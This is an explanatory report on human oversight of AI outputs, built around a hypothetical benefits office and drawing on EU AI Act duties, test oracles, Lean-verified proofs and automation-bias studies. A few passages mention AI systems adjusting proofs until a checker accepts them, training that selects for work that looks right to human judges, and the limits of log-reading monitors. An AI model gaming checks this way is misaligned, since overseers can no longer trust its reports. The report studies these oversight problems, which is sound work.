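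The regime can also hold an executive responsible for a bank's reliance on a supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier, which ran the platform, was ready.

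In late 2025, neither kind of ownership worked properly at West Midlands Police, in England. The force had assessed the risk of letting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham, and a local safety group barred them. The assessment cited trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying that the nonexistent match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary said that she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

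A fixture list would have exposed the mistake in minutes, but the force had no one who could say where each claim in the assessment came from and who had checked it. Guildford had the authority to withdraw the document, but he did not know how his staff had produced it. His departure cannot be attributed to the AI error alone, because inspectors also criticised how the force had gathered and presented other evidence. But it does show that holding a senior person accountable achieves little if they learn the facts only after the document has been used.

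### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, then makes a recommendation to a case handler. The benefits office's system does nearly the same thing, so it would almost certainly count as high-risk even though a caseworker has the final say.

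The draft guidelines also contain an exemption similar to the engineers' rule. An AI tool that improves the wording of a manager's completed staff evaluation is not high-risk, because it does not influence the manager's decision. By analogy, the office might avoid the strictest duties if its caseworkers decided each claim before the system wrote anything.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the articles that matter most to an owner. Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation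 that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Authority and a means of stopping the system match what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, while competence and understanding match what they call epistemic access. The requirements on support and automation bias cover self-control only indirectly. Neither article addresses whether an overseer's other duties give her a reason to let errors through. Neither requires a single named person to answer for an output, so a deployer could assign 20 trained people with stop buttons without making any one of them its owner.

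Article 27 comes closest to requiring a design in advance. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe how the body will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure. This in effect requires the office to settle the structure of its checks before deployment, but the law doesn't specify how many letters one person may review.

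None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that problems with technical standards helped delay them. The European Union's amending law of July 2026 applies them from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include benefits systems. Systems already in use by then are covered only once their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The benefits office could therefore start using its system in early 2027 and have more than three years before the law required it to appoint a competent overseer. If the supplier replaced the underlying model in the meantime, that might count as a significant change and bring the date forward.

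Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Organisations that break the article's rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

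Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a text counts as reviewed only if people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine its substance and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar, a quick approval, or a review by another AI system is not enough. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

Article 50 does not cover the office's letters, because private correspondence is not published text, but it would cover a page on the office's website about new benefit rules. The office could still adopt the Commission's definition for its letters, which is far more precise than "a human will review it". The rule about later changes would be particularly useful, because if the drafting system reformats or edits a letter after a caseworker has approved it, nobody has approved the version the claimant receives.

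Editorial responsibility is weaker than ownership. The European Commission accepts that a company or public agency can hold it, and asks only that the public can easily find the name and contact details of the responsible organisation, person or function. Readers then know whom to complain to, but an organisation can comply without deciding which of its staff can withdraw the text.

### Owning each letter or owning the process

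An office could make each caseworker responsible for every letter she approves, as lawyers are for what they sign. Claimants would then have someone who had looked at their case and could explain the decision. The caseworker would know which letters were hers, so she could not assume that a colleague had read them. She might also notice details that no general rule would catch, such as a son whose post still goes to his mother's address.

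If the office checks 1,000 letters a week and comparing each one with the file takes ten minutes, the checks take about 167 hours a week, which is the work of nearly five full-time caseworkers. If the office employs only one, she has about two minutes per letter. She would be the named owner, but she could not know enough to meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The office would have made her a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for errors she had little chance to catch.

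Owners of single letters also have trouble seeing patterns. Suppose ten of the week's 30 faulty letters have the same wrong deadline and five caseworkers share the work equally. Each caseworker would receive about two of the ten. Even if they corrected all ten, each might think the error was a small slip, and the system would make the same mistake the following week.

The process owner can see all ten and fix the cause. She can also hire more caseworkers, reduce the number of letters or stop using the system, so she should answer for an impossible workload. But she will not have read most of the letters. She may come to accept 30 faulty letters a week, even though a claimant who has lost her right to appeal deserves a better answer than "we took reasonable steps".

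Dividing the work between both kinds of owner seems sensible, but two overseers could each leave a problem to the other, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. There, a hiring manager decides whether to use the AI system's score for each applicant. A technician monitors the system's results across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. The manager can ignore a score, but only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring.

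A problem could go unaddressed when responsibility is split between the managers and the technician. Suppose the system transcribes interviews badly when applicants have a certain accent. Each manager who notices a garbled transcript ignores that one score and assumes the technician knows about the problem. The manager also has to fill posts quickly, which is a reason not to investigate. The technician sees an average error rate within its limits and assumes the managers are dealing with occasional bad transcripts. Everyone has done their task, yet many applicants with that accent have received unfairly low scores.

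People can still share responsibility. On Sterz and colleagues' account, two people who can both prevent a harm can each be fully responsible for it. Problems arise when each expects the other to act. An organisation can reduce this risk by making one person answerable for all the outputs together, even if several others can stop an output.

### Owners for the benefits office

The benefits office would probably do best with one owner for the whole process and a separate owner for each letter that could do serious harm. The process owner, here called the head of decisions, should be senior enough to stop the system without asking permission. The office should not judge her on how fast the backlog clears, because every stop would then count against her.

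The caseworker who approves a refusal or reduction should answer for it. Her name would go on the letter's internal record, and the office would have to give her the file and enough time to read it. Letters that award the full amount would have no individual owner unless the office decided to have someone check each one. The head of decisions would answer for them as a group.

| Owner | Answers for | Has the power to | Must know |
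|---|---|---|---|
| Head of decisions | All AI-drafted letters, the rules for checking them and the caseworkers' workload | Stop the system, change the rules, reject an update | How many errors caseworkers find, what claimants complain about, what the supplier has changed |
| Caseworker | Each refusal or reduction that she approves | Hold or rewrite the letter, and pause the batch if an error may have spread | The claimant's file, the benefit rules and the system's known weaknesses |
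| Supplier's product manager | Whether the drafting system works as the supplier described it | Correct the system or restore an earlier version | Test results, known faults and every change to the model or its instructions |

The caseworker's power to pause a batch matters because she will often be the first to see a problem. She should not need to prove that other letters are affected before she pauses it, and the head of decisions should decide whether to restart it. The head also needs a named deputy with the same powers, or the office will have no owner when the head is on holiday.

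The supplier cannot own the letters, because it has no duty to decide claims and may never learn that a particular letter was wrong. But it has information that the other owners need. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell deployers how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and which changes it has already planned. Until that duty applies, the office has to get the same information through its contract, along with advance notice of any other change. Abarca's fine suggests that the head of decisions should also ask the supplier for evidence rather than take its word.

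The office would take on many more duties if it built the system itself. Under Article 25, an organisation that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker would then normally have to provide documents, details of known faults and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The office should look for such a statement before it builds anything, because it could otherwise have to answer for a system whose workings it has no right to examine.

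## What an output is checked against

The head of decisions and her caseworkers can answer for the letters only if they have something to compare them with. Software testers also need a way to tell whether a program's result is correct without relying on the program itself. They call this a *test oracle*, and they call the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a small program that identifies leap years to show that a tester needs some source for the right answer. For 1900, the program returns "no". A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would report a fault, but the program is right, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Most real programs have no such short rule, and working out the right answers by hand takes a lot of effort.

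Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right answer. If D(a) means that the real oracle accepts a result and G(a) means that the result is correct, the oracle can have two virtues:

- It is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- It is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

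An unsound oracle misses errors, as the Turkish laboratory's wide limits did, while an incomplete one raises false alarms, as the Beijing hospital's tight limits did. Barr and colleagues say that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, so testers often settle for a partial oracle, which covers only some cases. If no automatic oracle is good enough, testers rely as a last resort on a person who knows what the program should do. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, warns in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are useful but sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

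An oracle in this sense combines a reference with a way of comparing outputs with it. Mughal and Bilal separate the two by asking what someone would point to when defending a verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which AI models wrote oracles or acted as them, and in 42 the verdict did not depend on any outside description of what the program should do. In 17 studies, the verdict rested mainly on what the model had learned in training. The benefits office would be in the same position if it asked a second AI system whether a letter looked right without giving it the claimant's file.

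Another 17 studies relied on the program's existing code or tests. This method catches later changes but treats any fault already in the program as correct. Similarly, an office that compared this week's letters with last week's would miss any error that appeared in both.

### Five kinds of reference

References differ in how firmly they settle a question. The firmest is usually a *formal specification*, a rule exact enough for a program to apply, such as the rule for leap years. It typically fails because someone wrote the wrong rule, which the program then applies every time.

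An *authoritative record* is a document or database that people have agreed to rely on. A published judgment settles whether a quotation from it is genuine, and a fixture list settles whether a football match took place. But many records are only evidence of something else, and they often fail because they are incomplete or out of date. For example, a benefits file may still state that a claimant lives with her son, although he moved out in March.

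A *later measured outcome* shows whether a prediction or diagnosis was right. For example, a biopsy can confirm what a radiologist saw on a scan. Outcomes can be more accurate than any record, but they arrive after the organisation has had to act, and often only for some cases. Doctors rarely take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looked healthy, so they may not learn about a missed tumour for years. The benefits office would learn of its mistakes from successful appeals, but only for claimants who appealed.

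A *written professional standard*, such as a clinical guideline or an accounting rule, records what a profession considers good work. It tends to fail when a case is unusual, or when it depends on a word like "reasonable" that two competent people can apply differently.

*Expert judgment* can handle cases that no rule covers. For example, a caseworker may recognise that a claimant's odd pattern of payments comes from seasonal work. But experts are inconsistent, and one who reads the AI system's draft before forming an opinion may adopt its conclusion.

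This order is a rough guide to how easily people can settle a disagreement about an output, not to accuracy. Mughal and Bilal say the same of their own ordering and point out that a faulty specification can be worse than a well-tested program used for comparison.

### What makes a reference usable

A reference needs *authority*, meaning that the people who rely on it accept that it settles the question. A caseworker's summary of the benefit rules may be accurate and convenient, but the law applies wherever the two differ.

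The standard of comparison also needs to be independent of the system that produced the output. Suppose the system that drafts a letter also summarizes the claimant's file. If it misreads the file, the summary and the letter will probably contain the same mistake, and in that case a caseworker won't catch it by comparing them. Mughal and Bilal describe degrees of independence in software, from a separately developed program, which gives the strongest comparison, to several programs written by the same AI model, which give the weakest.

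The reference must also give a clear pass or fail. A criterion such as "the reasons are adequate" leaves each caseworker to choose her own standard. The criterion "the letter identifies the document that shows savings above the limit" checks less, but two people who apply it will usually agree on the result.

The reference used to check an output must be the right version for the case, which is not always the newest. If benefit rates rise on 1 April, then in May a caseworker checking a letter about a March payment still needs the old rates.

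*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

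The engineer could have checked the advice against the wiki, but the wiki might have supported it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends making AI agents cite up-to-date sources. That would help if someone had recorded when each page was last confirmed, but a link to an old page would only make bad advice look well supported.

The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about what the company did next. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied requiring this in its own statement and to Fortune, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Proceed with caution'*. They also disagree about how far AI was to blame. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor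 in a pattern of incidents until someone deleted the reference. Amazon said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and called the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these accounts. But a senior engineer's approval would have stopped the bad advice only if she happened to know that the wiki was out of date or that the advice was wrong. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which deals with the mistakes it knows about. To prevent the next one, each wiki page needs an owner who must confirm it by a set date, and a visible warning once that date passes.

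### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can now check complicated AI output against the firmest standard available, the basic rules of logic. They write a theorem and its proof as code, and a program, most often Lean, checks every step. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI system had written in 11 days. People can know the proof is valid without reading all 13 million lines.

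Someone has to read the statement of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

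A Lean statement that differs from the intended theorem is more dangerous if it is true, because Lean will then accept a proof of it. The statement may, for example, be weaker than the intended theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

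Lean also checked only part of the work when an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The model found a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in its overall form but not smoothly. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that OpenAI gave two proofs and that only one has a Lean version so far. Lean's check covers the central theorem, but the papers also contain broader results, including that infinitely many such spaces exist, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out.

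The written argument can be wrong even when the theorem proved in Lean matches the one in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that they do not correspond. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem then has a valid proof in Lean, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check that step.

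Reading the statement of a formally proved theorem can be a large job. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the AI system proved the theorem, since a mistaken definition could easily have made it false.

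For high-risk cases, the Lean manual recommends that someone write the statement to be proved separately, in a trusted environment. A tool called Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The person who needs the result therefore controls the reference, and the supplier of the proof cannot quietly change it. For the same reason, the benefits office should write its own checking rules rather than accept the supplier's.

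The office could make its own version of the zero mistake. Suppose claimants have one calendar month to appeal and a programmer enters this as 30 days. For a letter sent on 1 July, the program would pass the wrong deadline, 31 July, and reject the correct one, 1 August. Someone who knows the law has to work through a few dates by hand, including some at the end of January, before the office relies on the rule.

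Much of what organisations ask AI systems to write, such as a market analysis or an account of a complaint, has no exact specification to check it against, as a proof has in the statement of its theorem. Nobody can say in advance exactly what a good analysis or a fair account must contain. However, a checker can often pick out some parts that can be compared with a firm reference.

### Splitting a letter into claims

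Suppose a letter dated 11 May tells a claimant that the office has refused her claim because her savings of £17,200 are above the £16,000 limit in regulation 12, and that she has until 11 June to appeal. The letter contains several claims that a program or a caseworker can check separately:

- Her bank statement shows whether she had £17,200.
- The official rates show whether the limit was £16,000 on the relevant date.
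- The text of the law shows whether regulation 12 sets that limit.
- A calendar shows whether 11 June is one month after 11 May.

The refusal can be wrong even if all four are correct. A note in the file may explain that £3,000 of the money belongs to the claimant's sister, who currently has no bank account. A caseworker has to judge whether that money counts as the claimant's savings, because the answer depends on the evidence and on how the office interprets the rules. She can spend most of her ten minutes on that question if she doesn't also have to check the calendar.

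Splitting a letter into claims has two weaknesses. First, the list of claims won't include anything the letter left out, such as an extra payment the claimant qualifies for, so the checker also needs a separate list of what this type of letter should cover. Second, the claims may each be correct but not support the conclusion, so someone still has to read the whole letter. Similarly, the results from the Chinese hospital's clotted samples were suspicious only in combination.

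The office does not know how many of its 30 faulty letters a week contain easily checked errors. It could find out during its trial by recording which reference exposed each error. If 20 of the 30 had wrong sums or dates, a better calculation would help more than extra caseworkers. If most had wrong reasons for refusal, the office would need more of its caseworkers' time.

### When experts disagree

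Two caseworkers may read the same note about a sister's money and reach different decisions. Software testing has a similar problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a program has a single true oracle (a standard for judging whether its behaviour is correct), because engineers and users may disagree with one another about what is correct.

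The office should measure this disagreement before it uses anyone's judgment as a reference. Two caseworkers could decide the same files without seeing the AI draft or each other's answers. The percentage of matching decisions can mislead, because people who approve nearly everything will agree often by luck. If each caseworker approved 95% of letters at random, they would agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

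κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Mughal and Bilal separately judged which of 385 papers to keep for their review, they agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.79. They would have agreed on a little over half by chance. The two random caseworkers would agree at almost the same rate as Mughal and Bilal, but their kappa would be zero.

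Mughal and Bilal also show how to handle disagreements with little extra work. They each marked papers "include", "maybe" or "exclude", and disagreed on 71. They kept a paper if the marks were "include" and "maybe", and dropped it if they were "exclude" and "maybe". They went back to the full text only for the eight papers that one had marked "include" and the other "exclude".

The benefits office can copy the method but should choose its own defaults, because a wrong refusal does more harm than an unnecessary paper in a review. If one caseworker would refuse and the other is unsure, the office should hold the letter. The two should then work out what they disagree about. If a fact is missing, the office should phone the claimant. If the rule is unclear, the head of decisions should decide how to apply it and record the decision with a date, so that the next claimant with a sister's money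 in her account gets the same answer. If a tribunal later overrules that decision, the tribunal's ruling becomes the reference.

When two caseworkers explain a refusal in different words, and both explanations are accurate and clear, the office should accept either. But when they disagree about the decision itself, the office cannot measure the AI system's errors precisely. If they disagree on 5% of refusals, a 3% error rate measured against one caseworker's opinion may mostly reflect which caseworker the office chose.

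### Testing a checker with a known answer

Once the office has a few cases with agreed answers, it can use them to test an AI system that evaluates other work. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, set out a seven-step procedure for this and tried it on a student chemistry report. The student turns a liquid, cyclohexene, into white crystals of adipic acid and calculates the yield, the amount produced as a percentage of the most the ingredients could have made.

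1. Establish the right answer without the AI system. Lavinda worked out by hand that the yield was about 55.5%.
2. Keep this correct version as the "known good" case.
3. Copy it and change one fact, to make a "known bad" case. One copy gave the amount of cyclohexene as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres.
4. Give each version to the AI system in a fresh conversation and compare its answers to neutral and searching questions. Lavinda first asked for an ordinary evaluation, then wrote that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. Finally, she asked for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent.
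5. Recalculate every number from the original data.
6. Find the exact point at which the AI system went wrong, and quote it.
7. Record which system gave the answers, how the tester reached it, and when.

ChatGPT found three of the five planted errors when asked for an ordinary evaluation and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant, but it did not correct them all. It first accepted the 2.75 litres, adjusted its calculation to fit and reported a yield of 51.2%. After the remark, it identified the mistaken unit but kept the 51.2%. Someone without the hand-calculated yield of 55.5% could easily have believed this figure, since the two are about equally plausible.

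The unaltered report is included to identify a checker that criticises everything. When Lavinda challenged ChatGPT about this report, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation but raised some vague doubts. Testing only faulty reports would have shown that the challenge helped, but not that it had this side effect.

These results show how the procedure works but do not establish how reliable ChatGPT is. Lavinda ran each case once and judged the answers herself, knowing which reports she had altered. Some of the altered reports differed from the original in more than one way. In July 2026, she used the free website, which did not show the underlying model.

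For the benefits office, the most useful part is the record Lavinda wants for each reference case: its source, the calculation, the expected conclusion, the range of acceptable answers, and who verified it and when. The office could prepare 20 letters documented this way from old files that two experienced caseworkers have decided. It could rerun them whenever the supplier changed the model, and plant similar errors to measure how many its caseworkers catch. It would have to withhold the cases from the supplier, which might otherwise tune the system to pass them.

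### Whether the standard must come from people

Li and colleagues argue that human judgment remains a structural requirement for any AI system that serves human purposes, even if programs can compare letters with files and AI systems can write those programs. Their argument is partly mathematical and partly about authority.

The mathematical part starts with two situations that leave identical records. Suppose a programming agent has to update service A, which it can reach only through a nickname. In one situation the nickname leads to service A, and in the other it leads to service B. The agent receives the same messages and writes the same log in both. A monitor that reads only the log must give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same log would not help. Some information has to come from outside, such as proof of which service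 the nickname leads to. Li and colleagues use the term *anchor* for the point where this information enters.

The other part is who decides what counts as correct. A program can apply a standard, but Li and colleagues argue that the right to set or revise it must trace back to a person or institution. They cite a chatbot on Air Canada's website that told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

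The proof shows that a checker needs outside information, but not that a human must supply it. An automatic lookup in a register of services would distinguish A from B. The proof also applies to human checkers, so a caseworker who reads a letter without the file lacks the information she needs to check it. Li and colleagues accept that machines can do the checking once someone has validated them.

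The claim about people therefore rests on authority, and that part of the argument follows largely from its starting assumption. Li and colleagues consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, under a standard set by an authorised person or institution. Anyone who thinks an AI system should sometimes set the standard would reject that assumption, and the mathematics would give them no reason to accept it.

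For a benefits office, the standard is the law. Legislators decide who is entitled to what, and tribunals interpret their rules. An AI system might learn to predict tribunal decisions better than any caseworker, and the office could then sensibly use it to check refusals. But if the tribunal decided differently from the prediction, the office would have to follow the tribunal.

Even if Li and colleagues are right, a standard can trace back to a person who never examined it. The head of decisions could sign 300 checking rules written by an AI system without reading one, and the authority would still formally be hers. Li and colleagues say that whoever signs needs adequate evidence, time and powers, but nothing in their proof shows whether she used them. The office could ask her to work through a sample of the rules with real files before she signs.

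### The reference list for the benefits office

The office can write its reference list before it sends the first letter. Each entry needs someone to keep it current and a test specific enough that a letter could fail it.

| Part of the letter | Reference | Kept current by | The letter passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the claimant | Her file, with the date on which she last confirmed each fact | Caseworker | It matches the file, and she has confirmed the facts within the past year |
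| Amount and start date | A separate calculation by the existing payment software | Payments manager | Both are identical |
| Rule cited | The official text of the law for the period concerned | Legal adviser | The rule was in force and allows this decision |
| Appeal deadline | The date of the letter plus one calendar month | Legal adviser | The dates are identical |
| Reason for a refusal or reduction | The documents in the file and the office's written guidance | Head of decisions | A caseworker who read the file before the draft reaches the same decision and can name the document that supports it |
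| Anything left out | A list of the payments and notices to consider for this type of claim | Head of decisions | It covers every item that applies |

The payment software does its own arithmetic, but it is less independent than it looks because it takes its facts from the same file as the AI system. If the file still lists the son who moved out, the letter and the calculation will agree on the wrong amount. Asking the claimant to confirm who lives with her is the only check on this list that could reveal the mistake.

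Sometimes the office will have no usable reference. The file may lack a bank statement, or the claimant may not have confirmed her household details in three years. The checker should then record "cannot check" and hold the letter until someone obtains what is missing. If the form offers only "pass" and "fail", a busy caseworker who sees nothing wrong will probably choose "pass".

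## How well people find errors in AI output

A caseworker checking a letter can miss a wrong date even with the claimant's file open beside it. To measure how well she finds errors, the office needs two numbers from *signal detection theory*: her *hit rate*, which is the share of wrong letters she flags, and her *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct letters she flags. It needs both because she could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every letter, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, without reading any of them.

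*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often people disagreed with wrong scores and with roughly correct ones from an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without help. They then saw the AI system's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly moved some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. Participants disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right.

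Judging a video is not the same as comparing a deadline with a calendar, but the figures show what such rates would mean for 1,000 letters, 30 of them wrong:

| | Wrong letters | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker flags the letter | 13 | 97 |
| Caseworker passes the letter | 17 | 873 |

The caseworkers would catch fewer than half of the errors, and only 13 of their 110 flags (12%) would be right. The office might accept that many false alarms, since each one means a second look at a letter, while a missed error can make a claimant lose her appeal. But a manager who knew only that her staff had flagged 110 letters might think they had caught every error.

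A caseworker can always raise her hit rate by flagging more letters. Signal detection theory therefore separates her *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong letters from correct ones, from her *criterion*, which is how suspicious she must be before she flags one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. For the experts in EduPanel, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.1. If caseworkers with this sensitivity became suspicious enough to catch 21 of the 30 wrong letters, the formula predicts that they would also flag about 264 correct ones. To catch more errors without so many false alarms, they would need something that makes wrong letters easier to recognise, such as better evidence or more knowledge.

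### What happens when the AI system is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported one of the best-known experiments on this question in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category for how likely it is to show cancer. Beside each image was a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

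| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This over-reliance on a machine's suggestions is called automation bias. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the AI system and chosen its error rate, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats results from simulated reading experiments as early evidence that needs further testing.

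In real screening, by contrast, AI support improved detection. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. This is compatible with the experiment, which isolated the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong, because the trial measured how well radiologists did overall with a system that was usually right. A system can therefore improve decisions on average even though people are bad at catching its mistakes.

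AI suggestions may help doctors reach the right diagnosis but also lead them to repeat the AI's errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI system displayed possible diagnoses during about half of them. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%).

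Much of this agreement came from cases that were difficult for both the doctors and the system, rather than from copying. The system had also been running unseen during the other consultations, and when its hidden suggestion was wrong, the doctors made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The remaining difference between the two sets of consultations could be chance. An experiment that only counts how often people agree with wrong output will therefore exaggerate automation bias. Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the system helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, while doctors did about 8 percentage points worse with it in the easiest quarter. One of the three researchers works for the system's maker.

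The most encouraging result comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). For each of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one general cardiologist at Stanford assessed the records with help from AMIE, a Google AI system, and another assessed them without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

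The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably hallucinated, or made up, something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. The trial counted only the hallucinations they reported, so it cannot show what share they caught, although O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee such a system identify most of them. The lower rate of errors in the finished assessments is better evidence that AMIE's mistakes did not do much damage.

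*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in ordinary care in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

### Why some checkers do better

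The cardiologists could check AMIE's output against the scan report. When AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle, they could see that the report did not mention one. They could also question AMIE, which then withdrew the claim. The radiologists had only the image and their own judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the benefits office, caseworkers would probably be better at finding wrong dates than wrong reasons for a refusal.

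Checkers also need to know the subject. A video on cell division in the EduPanel experiment put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI system identified the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the video's account as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge. The experts caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of planted errors that were four points out and 29% of those that were two points out. If the correct amount is £170, a checker should notice £1,700 more easily than £180, although the smaller error may still break the law.

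*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems may make errors unlike human ones, so reviewers who rely on knowing what colleagues tend to get wrong will look in the wrong places. It also argues that training a system on human approval selects for work that looks right to human judges. Both claims are arguments about AI-written research rather than measurements. The Spanish doctors, by contrast, often made the same mistakes as the AI system. A reviewer may miss either kind of error, by failing to recognise an unfamiliar one or by making the same mistake as the system.

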